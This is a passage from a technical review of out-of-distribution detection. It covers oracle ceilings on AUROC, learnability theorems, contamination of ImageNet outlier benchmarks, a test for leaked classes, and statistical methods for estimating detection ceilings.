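The formula predicts the measured loss well, with a rank correlation of 0.973 over 274 combinations of network and input. The next table compares the predicted and measured losses for three inputs, using the average length and cosine to calculate each prediction.

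| Input to the linear fit, ImageNet-1k | Length | Cosine | Predicted loss in $d'$ | Measured loss in $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 statistics that hide class identity | 1.61 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 13 random directions of the features | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| all features | 3.55 | 0.49 | 1.81 | 1.44 |

Lee and Kang point out that the formula needs only the training halves of the datasets, so it can show which fits will lose most without a separate hold-out test. But one of those halves comes from the target set, since $\Delta_t$ is the displacement of that set. The formula therefore can't predict the loss for outliers that nobody has collected.

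### Useful directions differ between outlier sets

The components that Li and colleagues selected for the Mahalanobis detector were just as specific to one outlier set. Those chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist, and those chosen for one of the other sets also failed to transfer.

Training the network on example outliers changes its features and therefore their ceiling. In a small test, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class, "outlier", containing cups and skyscrapers. The network then detected bottles and cans as outliers, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

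A larger test used a network trained on CIFAR-10 and taught to be uncertain about a broad collection of other photographs. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs.

### Learning from ID data alone

These experiments show that particular methods failed to carry over, while learnability theory concerns whether any method could succeed when its training data contain no outliers. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 conference paper from error rates to AUROC.

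Their definition starts with a family of possible situations, each a pair of an ID distribution $P$ and an outlier distribution $Q$. An algorithm receives $n$ random ID examples and returns a score $s_n$ from some class of allowed scores. Detection is learnable for the family if an algorithm exists whose expected shortfall satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sup_{s}\mathrm{AUROC}(s;P,Q) - \mathrm{AUROC}(s_n;P,Q)\Bigr] \le \varepsilon(n)$$

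for every pair in the family, where $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The first term is the best AUROC of any allowed score. When the class contains every function of the features, this is the true ceiling. So "learnable" doesn't mean that detection is nearly perfect, only that with enough ID data it comes close to the ceiling, however low that is.

The algorithm's output depends only on the ID examples, so if the family pairs the same $P$ with two outlier distributions, a single score has to be nearly optimal for both.

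Overlap can make it impossible to reach the ceiling without knowing the outliers. Suppose half of the ID images are cats and half are trucks, and that the network gives every cat one feature vector and every truck another. One outlier set contains dogs with exactly the features of cats, and another contains vans with exactly the features of trucks. Each set has a ceiling of 0.75. Reaching it for dogs requires ranking cats as more suspicious than trucks, which gives an AUROC of 0.25 for vans. Any score's two AUROCs average 0.5, so even with more photographs of cats and trucks, it would fall at least 0.25 short of the ceiling on at least one of the sets.

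Fang and colleagues prove a general version. They consider two outlier distributions that overlap the ID distribution in different regions, neither of which contains the other, and a set of allowed scores that includes the best one for each. Detection is then not learnable for a family that contains the ID distribution paired with each outlier distribution. So no useful class of scores works for all possible distributions.

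Minimizing the error rate is even harder, because the best decision in a region of overlap depends on how common outliers are. The detector should accept inputs there if outliers are rare and flag them if outliers are common. ID examples don't reveal the share of outliers, so when it is unknown, a single overlapping pair of ID and outlier distributions can rule out learning. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that knowing the share in advance makes learning possible in some of these cases.

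### Why separation is not enough

Even when the ID and outlier features never overlap, so that the ceiling is 1, a large amount of ID data may not reveal the boundary between them. Garov and Chaudhuri give an example in which the inputs are whole numbers and the only outlier is one number that never occurs in the ID data.

In a simplified version, the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000. One is the outlier and the other 999 are equally common ID inputs. After 499 training examples, at least 501 numbers have not appeared, and the outlier is among them. A detector that accepts all of these unseen numbers misses every outlier, while one that flags them all rejects more than half of the ID inputs. Since nothing distinguishes the outlier from the other unseen numbers, a detector can expect an AUROC of at most 0.75, whereas an oracle needs only one labelled outlier to reach 1.

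More examples would eventually settle the question for this list, but a longer list would need even more. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for every pair in the family, and non-uniformly learnable if the sample size needed may depend on the pair. The missing-number family is not uniformly learnable.

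Even non-uniform learning is provably impossible for the family of all non-overlapping pairs on continuous features. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs that have outliers in different places. If half of all inputs are outliers, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below 25% across the family, although a perfect rule exists for each pair.

The proof also disproves the 2022 paper's conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists within a class of rules that ordinary supervised learning can handle. The counterexample uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. This class is very simple, and the right rule is easy to pick from labelled examples but not from ID examples alone.

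Learning becomes possible with assumptions about where the outliers can be. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| a gap of at least a known width between ID inputs and outliers | yes | yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size | the detector can safely accept anything within that width of a training example |
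| a density of known smoothness, for either ID inputs or outliers | yes | yes, under the same condition | a smooth density cannot jump at the border, so few inputs lie close to it |
| a convex ID region in two or more dimensions | no | no | most ID inputs may lie exactly on the region's edge |
| a convex ID region, with ID inputs that have a density | yes | no | the detector can accept the smallest convex region around the training examples |

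Fang and colleagues add that when there is a gap and the feature space is bounded, the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible result. They also prove that learning is possible for non-overlapping pairs if the number of possible inputs is finite and the allowed scores include a perfect one for every pair. There are finitely many possible digital images, but the missing-number example shows that the sample may have to grow with the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for images.

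The gap assumption is plausible for many far outliers, but much less so for an unseen dog breed in a network that has learned all dogs as one class. Fang and colleagues say that some near outliers may overlap the ID data, and they leave open whether detecting near outliers is feasible. Even where a gap exists, the guarantee requires knowing its width in advance, and the number of training examples needed to cover the ID region can grow exponentially with the number of features.

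The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, in which an adversary picks the pair of distributions after seeing the method. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because nobody picks real data this way. The theorems prove that no detector can reach the ceiling for every possible outlier set, which leaves open whether any particular gap, such as the one on SSB-hard, can be closed.

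### When designers know what to expect

Sometimes the designers of a system know roughly which outliers will arrive. Suppose a hospital's tissue classifier keeps receiving slides of one other organ by mistake. The hospital can collect a few hundred of these slides and train a linear layer to recognise them. This layer is the oracle, and it can now serve as the detector. Its held-out score is a fair estimate of its performance on further slides from the same source. In this case, the ceiling for known outliers is the relevant one, and a post-hoc detector that falls far below it is a poor choice.

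Li and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They say the most natural way to fix a classifier that has no place for outliers is to add a class for "anything else", provided that the examples in that class share a common structure and represent what the system will encounter. They consider that condition unrealistic in many applications, such as autonomous driving, where the outliers differ each time.

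In an intermediate case, designers may have examples of some outliers but not of the ones the detector will encounter. Lee and Kang tested how much these examples help by varying the number of other outlier sets used for training. With class-ordered distances on ImageNet-1k, the AUROC on a new set rose from 0.848 with one training set to 0.901 with four, compared with 0.984 after training on the target set itself. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.670 with one set to 0.761 with five, compared with 0.930. The scores were still rising at the largest number of sets, so a broader collection might narrow the gap further.

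Small adjustments transfer much better to other outlier sets. MahaVar has one constant, which weights the variance of the class distances. When Lee and Kang tuned it on the single outlier set that OpenOOD reserves for validation, the average AUROC on each benchmark was within 0.0002 of the result from tuning on the other test sets. One constant can't encode much about a particular outlier set, so it also has little room to improve detection. On ImageNet-1k, the tuned score was only 0.003 better than VarRatio, which has no constant to tune.

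## How mislabelled and ambiguous outliers change the ceiling

SSB-hard counts photographs of rainbow lorikeets as outliers, although ImageNet-1k has a class called "lorikeet". A network that gives these birds features similar to those of other lorikeets is working correctly. But an oracle may then separate them poorly from ID images, and the lost AUROC will look like information missing from the features. A low ceiling is therefore evidence against the features only if the outliers don't belong to any ID class.

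### The arithmetic of contamination

Suppose that a share $e$ of the images labelled as outliers are really ID images, and that their features follow the same distribution $p$ as those of other ID images. Let $A$ be the ceiling for the genuine outliers, whose features have density $q$. The set as a whole then has density $(1-e)q + ep$, and its likelihood ratio is

$$\tilde L(z) = (1-e)\,L(z) + e.$$

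This ratio rises whenever $L$ rises, so the best score ranks images in the same order as before. In a share $1-e$ of pairs the outlier is genuine, and the best score ranks the pair correctly with probability $A$. In the remaining pairs both images are ID, so it is right half the time:

$$\text{ceiling} = (1-e)\,A + \frac{e}{2}$$

With $A = 0.99$ and $e = 0.10$, the ceiling is 0.941. The apparent irreducible error rises from 1% to 5.9% even though the features are the same, and the mislabelled tenth of the images causes 85% of that 5.9%.

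Label errors are also common among the images that ordinary classifiers get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the relabelled ImageNet validation set from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) to check images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all validation images. The task was object classification rather than outlier detection, but labels are likewise the first thing to check when an oracle keeps confusing certain outliers with ID images.

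Mislabelled outliers affect FPR@95 even more. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts about 95% of the mislabelled outliers, so with $e = 0.10$ a perfect detector would have an FPR@95 of 9.5%.

### What the 2023 audit found

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet outlier sets for objects from ImageNet-1k classes, leaving out unclear cases. They found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi.

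Some of the overlap comes from whole classes, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1k. Other overlaps are incidental, such as a zebra among the "striped" images in Textures, and comparing class names would not reveal them.

In-distribution (ID) objects in an outlier test set can make a better model look worse. One photograph shows a flying fox, an animal outside ImageNet-1k, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark counted a false positive. A ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark counted a correct detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from four test sets, FPR@95 fell by more than half in some cases, and the Mahalanobis detector improved more than maximum softmax probability on each set.

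They built NINCO to avoid these errors. They consulted dictionaries and biological taxonomies for each candidate class. While inspecting the images, they kept a classifier's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the 1,000 ID classes. They discarded any image they couldn't decide about.

Some of NINCO's classes are still very hard. With one vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution. Networks often confuse these seals with the ImageNet-1k class "sea lion". But a transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K images classified 92% of them as fur seals. The images therefore show the difference between the two animals, so mislabelling doesn't explain the detector's failure.

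Papers differ in how they have responded to the audit. *NegRefine* (2025) cites the audit's figures and replaces Places and the full Textures set with NINCO and the images left after the cleaning. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* still tests on SSB-hard and Textures. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a newer dataset of 3.1 million images, includes its own check, in which inspectors found 25 unexpected objects in 63,936 images. Contamination at that rate would lower a ceiling by about 0.0002.

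### Contaminated sets with high oracle scores

We can test the contamination formula's predictions against existing oracle scores. The third column below gives the highest possible AUROC, assuming that the ID images in each set are a random sample of ID images and that every other image is perfectly separable. The last column gives the scores of the linear oracles that Long and colleagues trained on a ResNet-50.

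| Outlier set | ID images found in the audit | Ceiling by the formula, with $A = 1$ | Linear oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.792 | 0.968 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.872 | 0.993 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.976 | 0.971 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| NINCO | none, by design | 1.000 | 0.936 |

On SSB-hard and Textures, the oracle's AUROC is far higher than the formula allows, so the mislabelled images in those datasets can't be a random sample of ID images. Even if the SSB-hard oracle separated every genuine outlier perfectly, it would need an AUROC of about 0.92 on the mislabelled images to reach 0.968 overall.

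One way to do that is to exploit an uneven mix of classes. If all the mislabelled images were lorikeets, for example, flagging every lorikeet would cost the oracle almost nothing. The earlier ceiling of $1 - s/2$, for outliers that exactly copy a share $s$ of the ID images, becomes the following when only a share $e$ of the outliers are copies and the rest are perfectly separable:

$$1 - \frac{es}{2}.$$

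Setting $s = 1$ gives the contamination formula. For SSB-hard, a ceiling of 0.968 would correspond to $s \approx 0.15$. The mislabelled images may also differ from ID images in other ways, for example by showing the familiar object only in the background.

This changes how to interpret the large gap on SSB-hard, where the best detector scored only 0.772. A detector loses AUROC for correctly accepting a lorikeet, while the oracle gains AUROC by learning to flag familiar objects. If the mislabelled images got the same scores as other ID images, the best detector's AUROC on the genuine outliers would be 0.966. That estimate is probably too high, since the best detector for the same network reached only 0.852 on NINCO. Still, mislabelled images account for part of the gap that seemed to show a failure of detectors.

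On OpenImage-O, contamination could account for most of the oracle's error of 0.029. On NINCO, it can't plausibly account for the error of 0.064, so overlapping features and the limits of a linear oracle are more likely causes.

### Why ImageNet-OOD is harder to blame

Li and colleagues attribute their oracle's errors on ImageNet-OOD to indistinguishable features. Whether they are right depends on how carefully Yang and colleagues chose the dataset's images.

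They started from the classes of ImageNet-21K and removed those of ImageNet-1k, together with their ancestors and descendants in WordNet, the tree of concepts behind both collections. They also excluded the branch for living organisms, because the tree misses some overlaps there. "Herbivore", for example, contains pictures of cattle but isn't an ancestor of "cattle". They then spent about 20 hours comparing related classes by eye, using 50 random images per class.

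A final six-hour review covered the 1,000 images whose ResNet-50 features were closest to those of ImageNet-1k images. Any mislabelled images in this group were the most likely to lower a ceiling. The reviewers removed classes such as "aqualung", whose photographs mostly show scuba divers, and individual images that they could not tell from ID ones.

However, it did not cover every image. The final list still includes "bird feeder", "aviary" and "fishbowl", and ImageNet-1k has classes for many birds and for goldfish. There appears to be no published count of how many of these birds and goldfish remain in the pictures.

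For the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, the irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was just over 5%. Random contamination could explain all of it only if more than a tenth of the set, or about 3,200 images, were indistinguishable from ID images. That much contamination is possible, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 20% to 53% of the images in five other sets drawn from ImageNet-21K.

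But label errors probably explain only a small part of the 5%. In SSB-hard, 41.6% of the images are ID, and they lower the ResNet-50 oracle's performance by at most 0.032. The few stray birds and fish left in a curated set should lower it much less.

### Outliers that no relabelling settles

Careful annotators would still disagree about some images because the definition of an outlier is unsettled. An unseen dog breed is a new class if the task is to identify breeds, but not if it is to find dogs. If unseen breeds count as ID, detectors on the network with a single "dog" class are correct to score near chance, which is what the formula gives for $e = 1$.

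The definition determines whether information missing from a network's features counts as an error, but it doesn't change what the features contain. If they carry no information about breed, they carry none under either definition.

Sketches and other renditions of familiar objects pose the opposite problem. Oracles separate the renditions in ImageNet-R from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.964, but a detector for new classes should accept these images, and if it scored close to 0.964 it would be rejecting them.

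Failure detection avoids the question of what an image shows by counting it as ID if the classifier names it correctly and as an outlier otherwise. The same sketch can therefore be ID for one network and an outlier for another. Yang and colleagues compared new-class detection with failure detection on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-OOD, averaging over 13 networks. The largest logit was slightly better than maximum softmax probability at detecting new classes (0.805 against 0.798) but worse at detecting failures (0.841 against 0.869). Its small lead on new classes came from scoring misclassified images from known classes as more familiar.

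Labellers must also choose how to treat images with several objects. Under Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule, the image of the flying fox with oranges is ID because oranges are visible, but someone using a detector to find unknown animals would want the image flagged as OOD.

NINCO excludes images that remained ambiguous, which makes its labels more reliable but removes cases that a deployed system will meet. ID data also contain ambiguous images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,597 ImageNet validation images without a confirmed class and found 655 outliers, 962 ID images and 980 that stayed ambiguous.

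### A trained class labelled as an outlier

A labelling mistake can also raise the ceiling. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an example in a benchmark of scanned documents, where the outliers were memos. The detector switched off parts of the network at random, summarised how the representation changed, and applied a Mahalanobis distance to the summary. Its AUROC was 0.326, far below chance, while a linear oracle on the same summary scored 1.000.

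The network had learned "memo" as one of its classes, and the data for fitting the detector also included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as in-distribution. The oracle did so well because the network had learned to distinguish memos from other documents, and the ID test documents came from the other classes.

Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training data, trained the network again five times and refitted the detectors.

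| AUROC, mean of five runs | Detector under study | Mahalanobis on the network's features | Nearest neighbours on the network's features | Linear oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memos in the training data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| memos removed | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

Removing the memos from the training data cut the oracle's lead over the best detector from 0.366 to 0.048, so the faulty benchmark had created most of the apparent gap. Someone who saw only the 0.366 gap might have concluded that the detectors failed to use information that the features plainly contained.

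### A test for leaked classes

Balachandran turned this pattern into a test that flags a benchmark if a linear oracle scores at least 0.95 while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors both score below 0.65. A high oracle score alone would not be a useful warning, because oracles also scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the clean benchmarks in the validation.

That validation used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. Balachandran set up 20 cases with a leaked class and 32 clean ones. Twenty of the clean cases used the same network and "outlier" class as a leaked case but excluded that class from the detector's fitting data. The other 12 took their outliers from a different dataset.

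The test caught 18 of the 20 leaks and wrongly flagged one of the 32 clean cases. Both misses involved CIFAR-10's cats, which the detectors scored as fairly unusual even with cats in the fitting data. In the matched cases, which used the same network, the better detector scored between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class in the fitting data and between 0.81 and 1.00 with it excluded, so the difference came from the fitting data.

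These rates are less certain than 52 cases suggest, because the cases all come from the same four networks. Balachandran gives a 95% interval of 70% to 97% for the share of leaks caught. The original leak is also borderline. When the test ran on the network's ordinary features, it flagged the memos in only two of five runs.

Balachandran next applied the test to 24 standard pairs of a trained network and an outlier set. The test flagged only the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, where the oracle scored 0.953 and the better detector 0.635. This pair had also caused the false alarm in the validation, and it has no leak. Many objects in CIFAR-100's narrow classes resemble those in CIFAR-10's broad ones, so the detectors score the two sets of images similarly. The audit therefore found no leaked class in the 24 pairs.

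A benchmark can pass the test even when many of its outliers belong to familiar classes. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images show classes that a CIFAR-10 network already knows. The oracles still scored 1.000, presumably because they learned what distinguishes the two collections, while the better detector scored 0.803 on one network and 0.767 on the other. The test missed the overlap because it checks for classes that leaked into the detector's fitting data, not for familiar objects from another source.

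*Testing the Test* (2026) proposes an index for a different fault, outliers whose nearest neighbours in feature space are mostly ID images. In Balachandran's reimplementation, this index separated leaked cases from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.52, against 0.995 for the leak test. The comparison favours the leak test because images from a leaked class cluster together, and their nearest neighbours are mostly from the same class. An overlap index like this one is better suited to cases like the unseen dog breeds.

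### The gap that remains on clean data

On the corrected benchmark, the oracle scored between 0.87 and 1.00 across 19 clean settings with images, text and documents, and it still usually beat the best detector. The difference was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near outliers. It was largest for a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where the oracle scored 0.882 and the best detector 0.595.

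An earlier version of the paper reported that the gap grows as outliers get nearer to the ID data, with a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and distance. Balachandran retracted the claim because the distance measure was a detector's own score, which made the result circular. With a measure that didn't depend on any detector, the correlation was −0.035.

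## How to estimate a ceiling

A linear oracle may score no better than chance even when the features separate outliers from ID inputs almost perfectly. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number. Half of the ID inputs cluster around −3 and half around +3, the outliers cluster around 0, and every cluster has a variance of 1. A linear oracle can only rank inputs from low to high or from high to low. Either way, the outliers outrank nearly all of one ID cluster and almost none of the other, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

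Closeness to zero is a much better score. It ranks an outlier $Z$ and an ID input $X$ correctly when $|X| > |Z|$, which happens when $X-Z$ and $X+Z$ have the same sign. If $X$ comes from the right-hand cluster, $X-Z$ and $X+Z$ are independent Gaussians with mean 3 and variance 2, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 + \left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt2}\right)\right]^2 \approx 0.967.$$

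The left-hand cluster gives the same result by symmetry. The likelihood ratio of outlier to ID is proportional to $1/\cosh(3z)$, which falls as $|z|$ grows, so no score can do better than 0.967, the true ceiling. Li and colleagues take one minus the linear oracle's score as the irreducible error, which here would give 50% instead of 3.3%. Even the Mahalanobis detector, which uses no outliers, scores about 0.93, because zero is far from both class means.

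Something similar can happen with many features. If the outliers' mean equals the overall ID mean, every linear score has the same average for both groups. Long and colleagues plotted the features of their network trained on separate dog breeds, and most of the unseen breeds lay in the gaps between familiar ones.

### Training more than one oracle

Long and colleagues chose a linear probe because standard networks also end in a linear layer, so the probe measures what the network could use. When they replaced the probe with a small neural network with 2,048 hidden units, the score rose on all eight outlier sets. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50 features. The percentages are the share of each outlier set that the oracle trained on.

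| Outlier set | Linear, 10% | Linear, 50% | Small network, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.954 | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| NINCO | 0.899 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Textures | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| iNaturalist | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.954 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.605 | 0.665 | 0.689 |

The network lowers the linear probe's error from 3.2% to 1.4% on SSB-hard and from 6.4% to 3.8% on NINCO. These differences matter because an estimate of irreducible error depends on the scores themselves. Long and colleagues argue that the linear probe is good enough because both oracles rank the benchmarks in the same order. The order is nearly the same (SSB-hard and OpenImage-O swap places), and a correct ranking is enough for choosing benchmarks.

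A careful estimate therefore uses at least three oracles. A linear probe has few parameters and handles scarce data best. A small neural network can learn curved boundaries. A nearest-neighbour oracle scores an input by the share of outliers among its closest labelled examples. It assumes nothing about the boundary's shape, but uninformative features can dominate its distances. More flexibility doesn't guarantee a higher score. On CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang's neural network did slightly worse than their linear fit.

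Each oracle's population score is a lower bound on the ceiling, so the highest score is the most informative. Agreement between oracles is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that they have reached the ceiling. The linear and neural-network probes in the materials benchmark differed by only 0.023 on average, but as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, such probes don't measure all the information in the features.

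### Preparing the data

Lee and Kang keep the network frozen, run each image through it once and store the features, so every oracle works from identical vectors. ID and outlier images need the same resizing, cropping and compression, since an oracle can learn differences in processing as easily as differences in content. The ID images should also be new to the network. Networks often fit their training images unusually closely, and an oracle could detect that instead of familiarity with the classes.

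Equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers make training easier. With 99 ID inputs for every outlier, a classifier can be 99% accurate by labelling everything ID, yet detect no outliers. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) traces this problem to training that minimises the overall error, and proposes moving the classifier's cutoff. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, but an oracle trained on only a handful of outliers still learns little about them.

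The balanced data must then be split into three parts, for training, tuning and testing. Tuning covers every choice that depends on a score, including the penalty on large weights, the number of neighbours, when to stop training and which oracle to report. If any of these choices is based on the test images, the reported score is partly luck and may exceed the true ceiling. Lee and Kang avoid this by choosing the penalty on a further split of the training half.

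Two published recipes give reasonable starting points:

- Long and colleagues train their linear probe on half of the outlier set, using the Adam optimiser for 10 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. One setting takes about 10 minutes on a single GPU.
- Yu and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the balanced data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. Their linear probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Their neural network has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and stops early if its score on a tenth of the training data hasn't improved for 20 rounds.

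Cross-validation suits small datasets because every example contributes to the test score. Yu and colleagues also recompute the feature scaling in each round so that no information leaks from the test part.

### Plotting the score against training size

A held-out score can be low simply because the oracle was trained on too few examples. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of training data shows whether the score has levelled off.

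Long and colleagues did this with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each outlier set and describe the scores as stable. This holds on iNaturalist, but on NINCO, going from 10% to 50% cuts the apparent irreducible error from 10.1% to 6.4%. At 10%, the probe has about 590 outliers and as many ID images, each with 2,048 features. With fewer images than features, a linear classifier can generally fit any labelling perfectly, so much of what the probe learns comes from chance patterns in the training images.

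The last steps of the curve matter most. Between 40% and 50%, the NINCO score rose by only 0.001, while the ImageNet-V2 score rose from 0.656 to 0.665. The ImageNet-V2 score therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as the features, and the true ceiling could be well above 0.665.

Plotting the oracle's training score alongside its held-out score helps find the cause of a shortfall. If the training score is close to 1 and the held-out score is much lower, more data or a stronger penalty may help. If both level off at the same low value, that kind of oracle has probably reached its limit, although a more flexible one might do better.

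This is a reason for caution about the phonon results in the materials benchmark. The balanced test sets had 98 materials per group on average, so each round of cross-validation trained a probe on about 157 materials with up to 256 features. A near-chance score from so little data is weak evidence that the encoder lost the information. The perovskite sets were much larger, with 1,274 materials per group.

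### Permutation tests and intervals

An oracle can score above 0.5 by luck even if the features of the two groups follow the same distribution. A permutation test measures how much luck can achieve. It shuffles the ID and outlier labels, repeats the whole procedure (including any tuning), and records the score. Yu and colleagues did this 100 times for each setting and calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{100 + 1}.$$

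The smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so a setting could pass at the 1% level only if its real score beat all 100 shuffled scores. In the strongest settings, the real score was 18 to 33 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

If an oracle's AUROC is significantly above chance, the features of the two groups differ, though the difference may be too small to be useful. An oracle may fail this test only because the sample is small. With $n$ examples per group, a chance-level AUROC has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$, so an oracle needs an AUROC of roughly 0.60 to pass at the 1% level with 98 examples per group, but only 0.53 with 1,274.

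Statisticians used classifiers this way before outlier-detection researchers did. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) trains a binary classifier to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Any classifier gives a valid test, since a poor one misses real differences but doesn't create false ones. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), the usual version wastes data on training and has little power, because its statistic, held-out accuracy, can take only a limited number of values. Cross-validation reduces the waste, and AUROC is a finer measure because it uses the ranking of every pair made up of one point from each sample.

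Once an oracle clearly beats chance, the uncertainty of its score matters more than the p-value. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of $A$ with $n$ test examples per group:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n-1)\,(Q_1 + Q_2 - 2A^2)}{n^2}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For an AUROC of 0.95 with 1,000 examples per group, the standard error is about 0.005. The 95% interval is therefore 0.94 to 0.96, which puts the apparent irreducible error between 4% and 6%. With 100 examples per group, the interval widens to between 0.92 and 0.98.

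The formula assumes that test images are independent and that the oracle is fixed, but neither assumption quite holds. NINCO has only 64 classes, and photographs of one species resemble each other, so resampling whole classes gives a more realistic interval than resampling individual images. Training also adds variation. Across three training seeds for the underlying networks, the standard deviation of Yu and colleagues' average linear-probe score was at most 0.009 for each property, but the standard deviation for individual settings reached 0.092. In 25 of the 264 settings, whether the probe reached their cutoff of 0.55 depended on the seed.

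When comparing an oracle with a detector, it's best to score both on the same test images and compute an interval for the difference. An unusually easy test sample raises both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference.

### Choosing what to hold out

An oracle's score also depends on what separates its training outliers from its test outliers.

| Split of the outliers | New in the test | Question it answers |
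|---|---|---|
| by image | photographs | Do the features separate this outlier set from ID inputs? |
| by class | classes from the same collection | Does a rule learned from some new classes recognise others? |
| by dataset | the whole collection | Does the rule work on outliers from another source? |

Splitting by image puts NINCO's photographs of Galápagos fur seals in both halves, so the oracle can learn what fur seals look like. Training on 32 of NINCO's classes and testing on the other 32 prevents this, but the oracle can still use whatever all NINCO photographs have in common, such as their source. Only splitting by dataset prevents the oracle from using either.

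Only the split by image estimates the ceiling for a given pair of datasets, because the training outliers must come from the same distribution as the test outliers. Near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, should be kept on the same side of the split. Otherwise the oracle can score well by memorizing particular scenes.

Scores from the other two splits can be low even if the features allow perfect separation, since the oracle may have learned the wrong rule. Those splits are closer to the conditions a deployed detector faces. Lee and Kang's oracles lost most or all of their advantage on new outlier sets. They note that researchers in domain generalisation, the study of how models cope with new data sources, call any choice that uses the test source "oracle selection" and ask for it to be disclosed.

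### Approaching the ceiling from above

Better oracles, more data and careful tuning all raise the lower bound on the ceiling. Proving that information is missing requires an upper bound, and one way to get it is through the balanced Bayes error $e$, the lowest possible error rate for single inputs. Since total variation distance equals $1-2e$, a lower bound $e_{\text{low}}$ on the Bayes error limits it to at most $1-2e_{\text{low}}$. Putting that into the earlier bound on AUROC gives

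$$\text{true ceiling} \;\le\; 1 - 2e_{\text{low}}^2.$$

An oracle's own error rate can't serve as $e_{\text{low}}$, because it is at least as high as the Bayes error. The proxy A-distance, which researchers who adapt models to new data use to measure how far apart two datasets are, has the same limitation. They train a classifier to tell the datasets apart and calculate $2(1-2\varepsilon)$ from its held-out error rate $\varepsilon$. The result equals twice the total variation distance if the classifier is the best possible, but a weaker classifier gives a smaller value, so a small A-distance can mean either similar features or a poor classifier.

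Cover and Hart's classic result does give a lower bound. Let $r$ be the error rate of a rule that labels each input like its nearest labelled neighbour. With unlimited data, that neighbour lies so close that both points have the same probability $\eta$ of being outliers. Their labels then disagree with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. The best rule is wrong at that point with probability $m = \min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, so the disagreement is $2m(1-m)$. Averaging over all inputs gives $r \le 2e(1-e)$, and solving for $e$ gives

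$$e \;\ge\; \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

If the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong for 18% of inputs, the Bayes error is at least 10%, and the ceiling is at most 0.98. The Bayes error also can't exceed 18%, so the ceiling is at least 0.82. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses the same lower bound on the Bayes error to estimate how well any attacker could identify which website someone is visiting.

The resulting limit on AUROC is loose. For example, two Gaussians with equal variance and a ceiling of 0.95 have a Bayes error of 12.2%. Someone who knew this error exactly but nothing else about the features could conclude only that the ceiling is at most 0.970.

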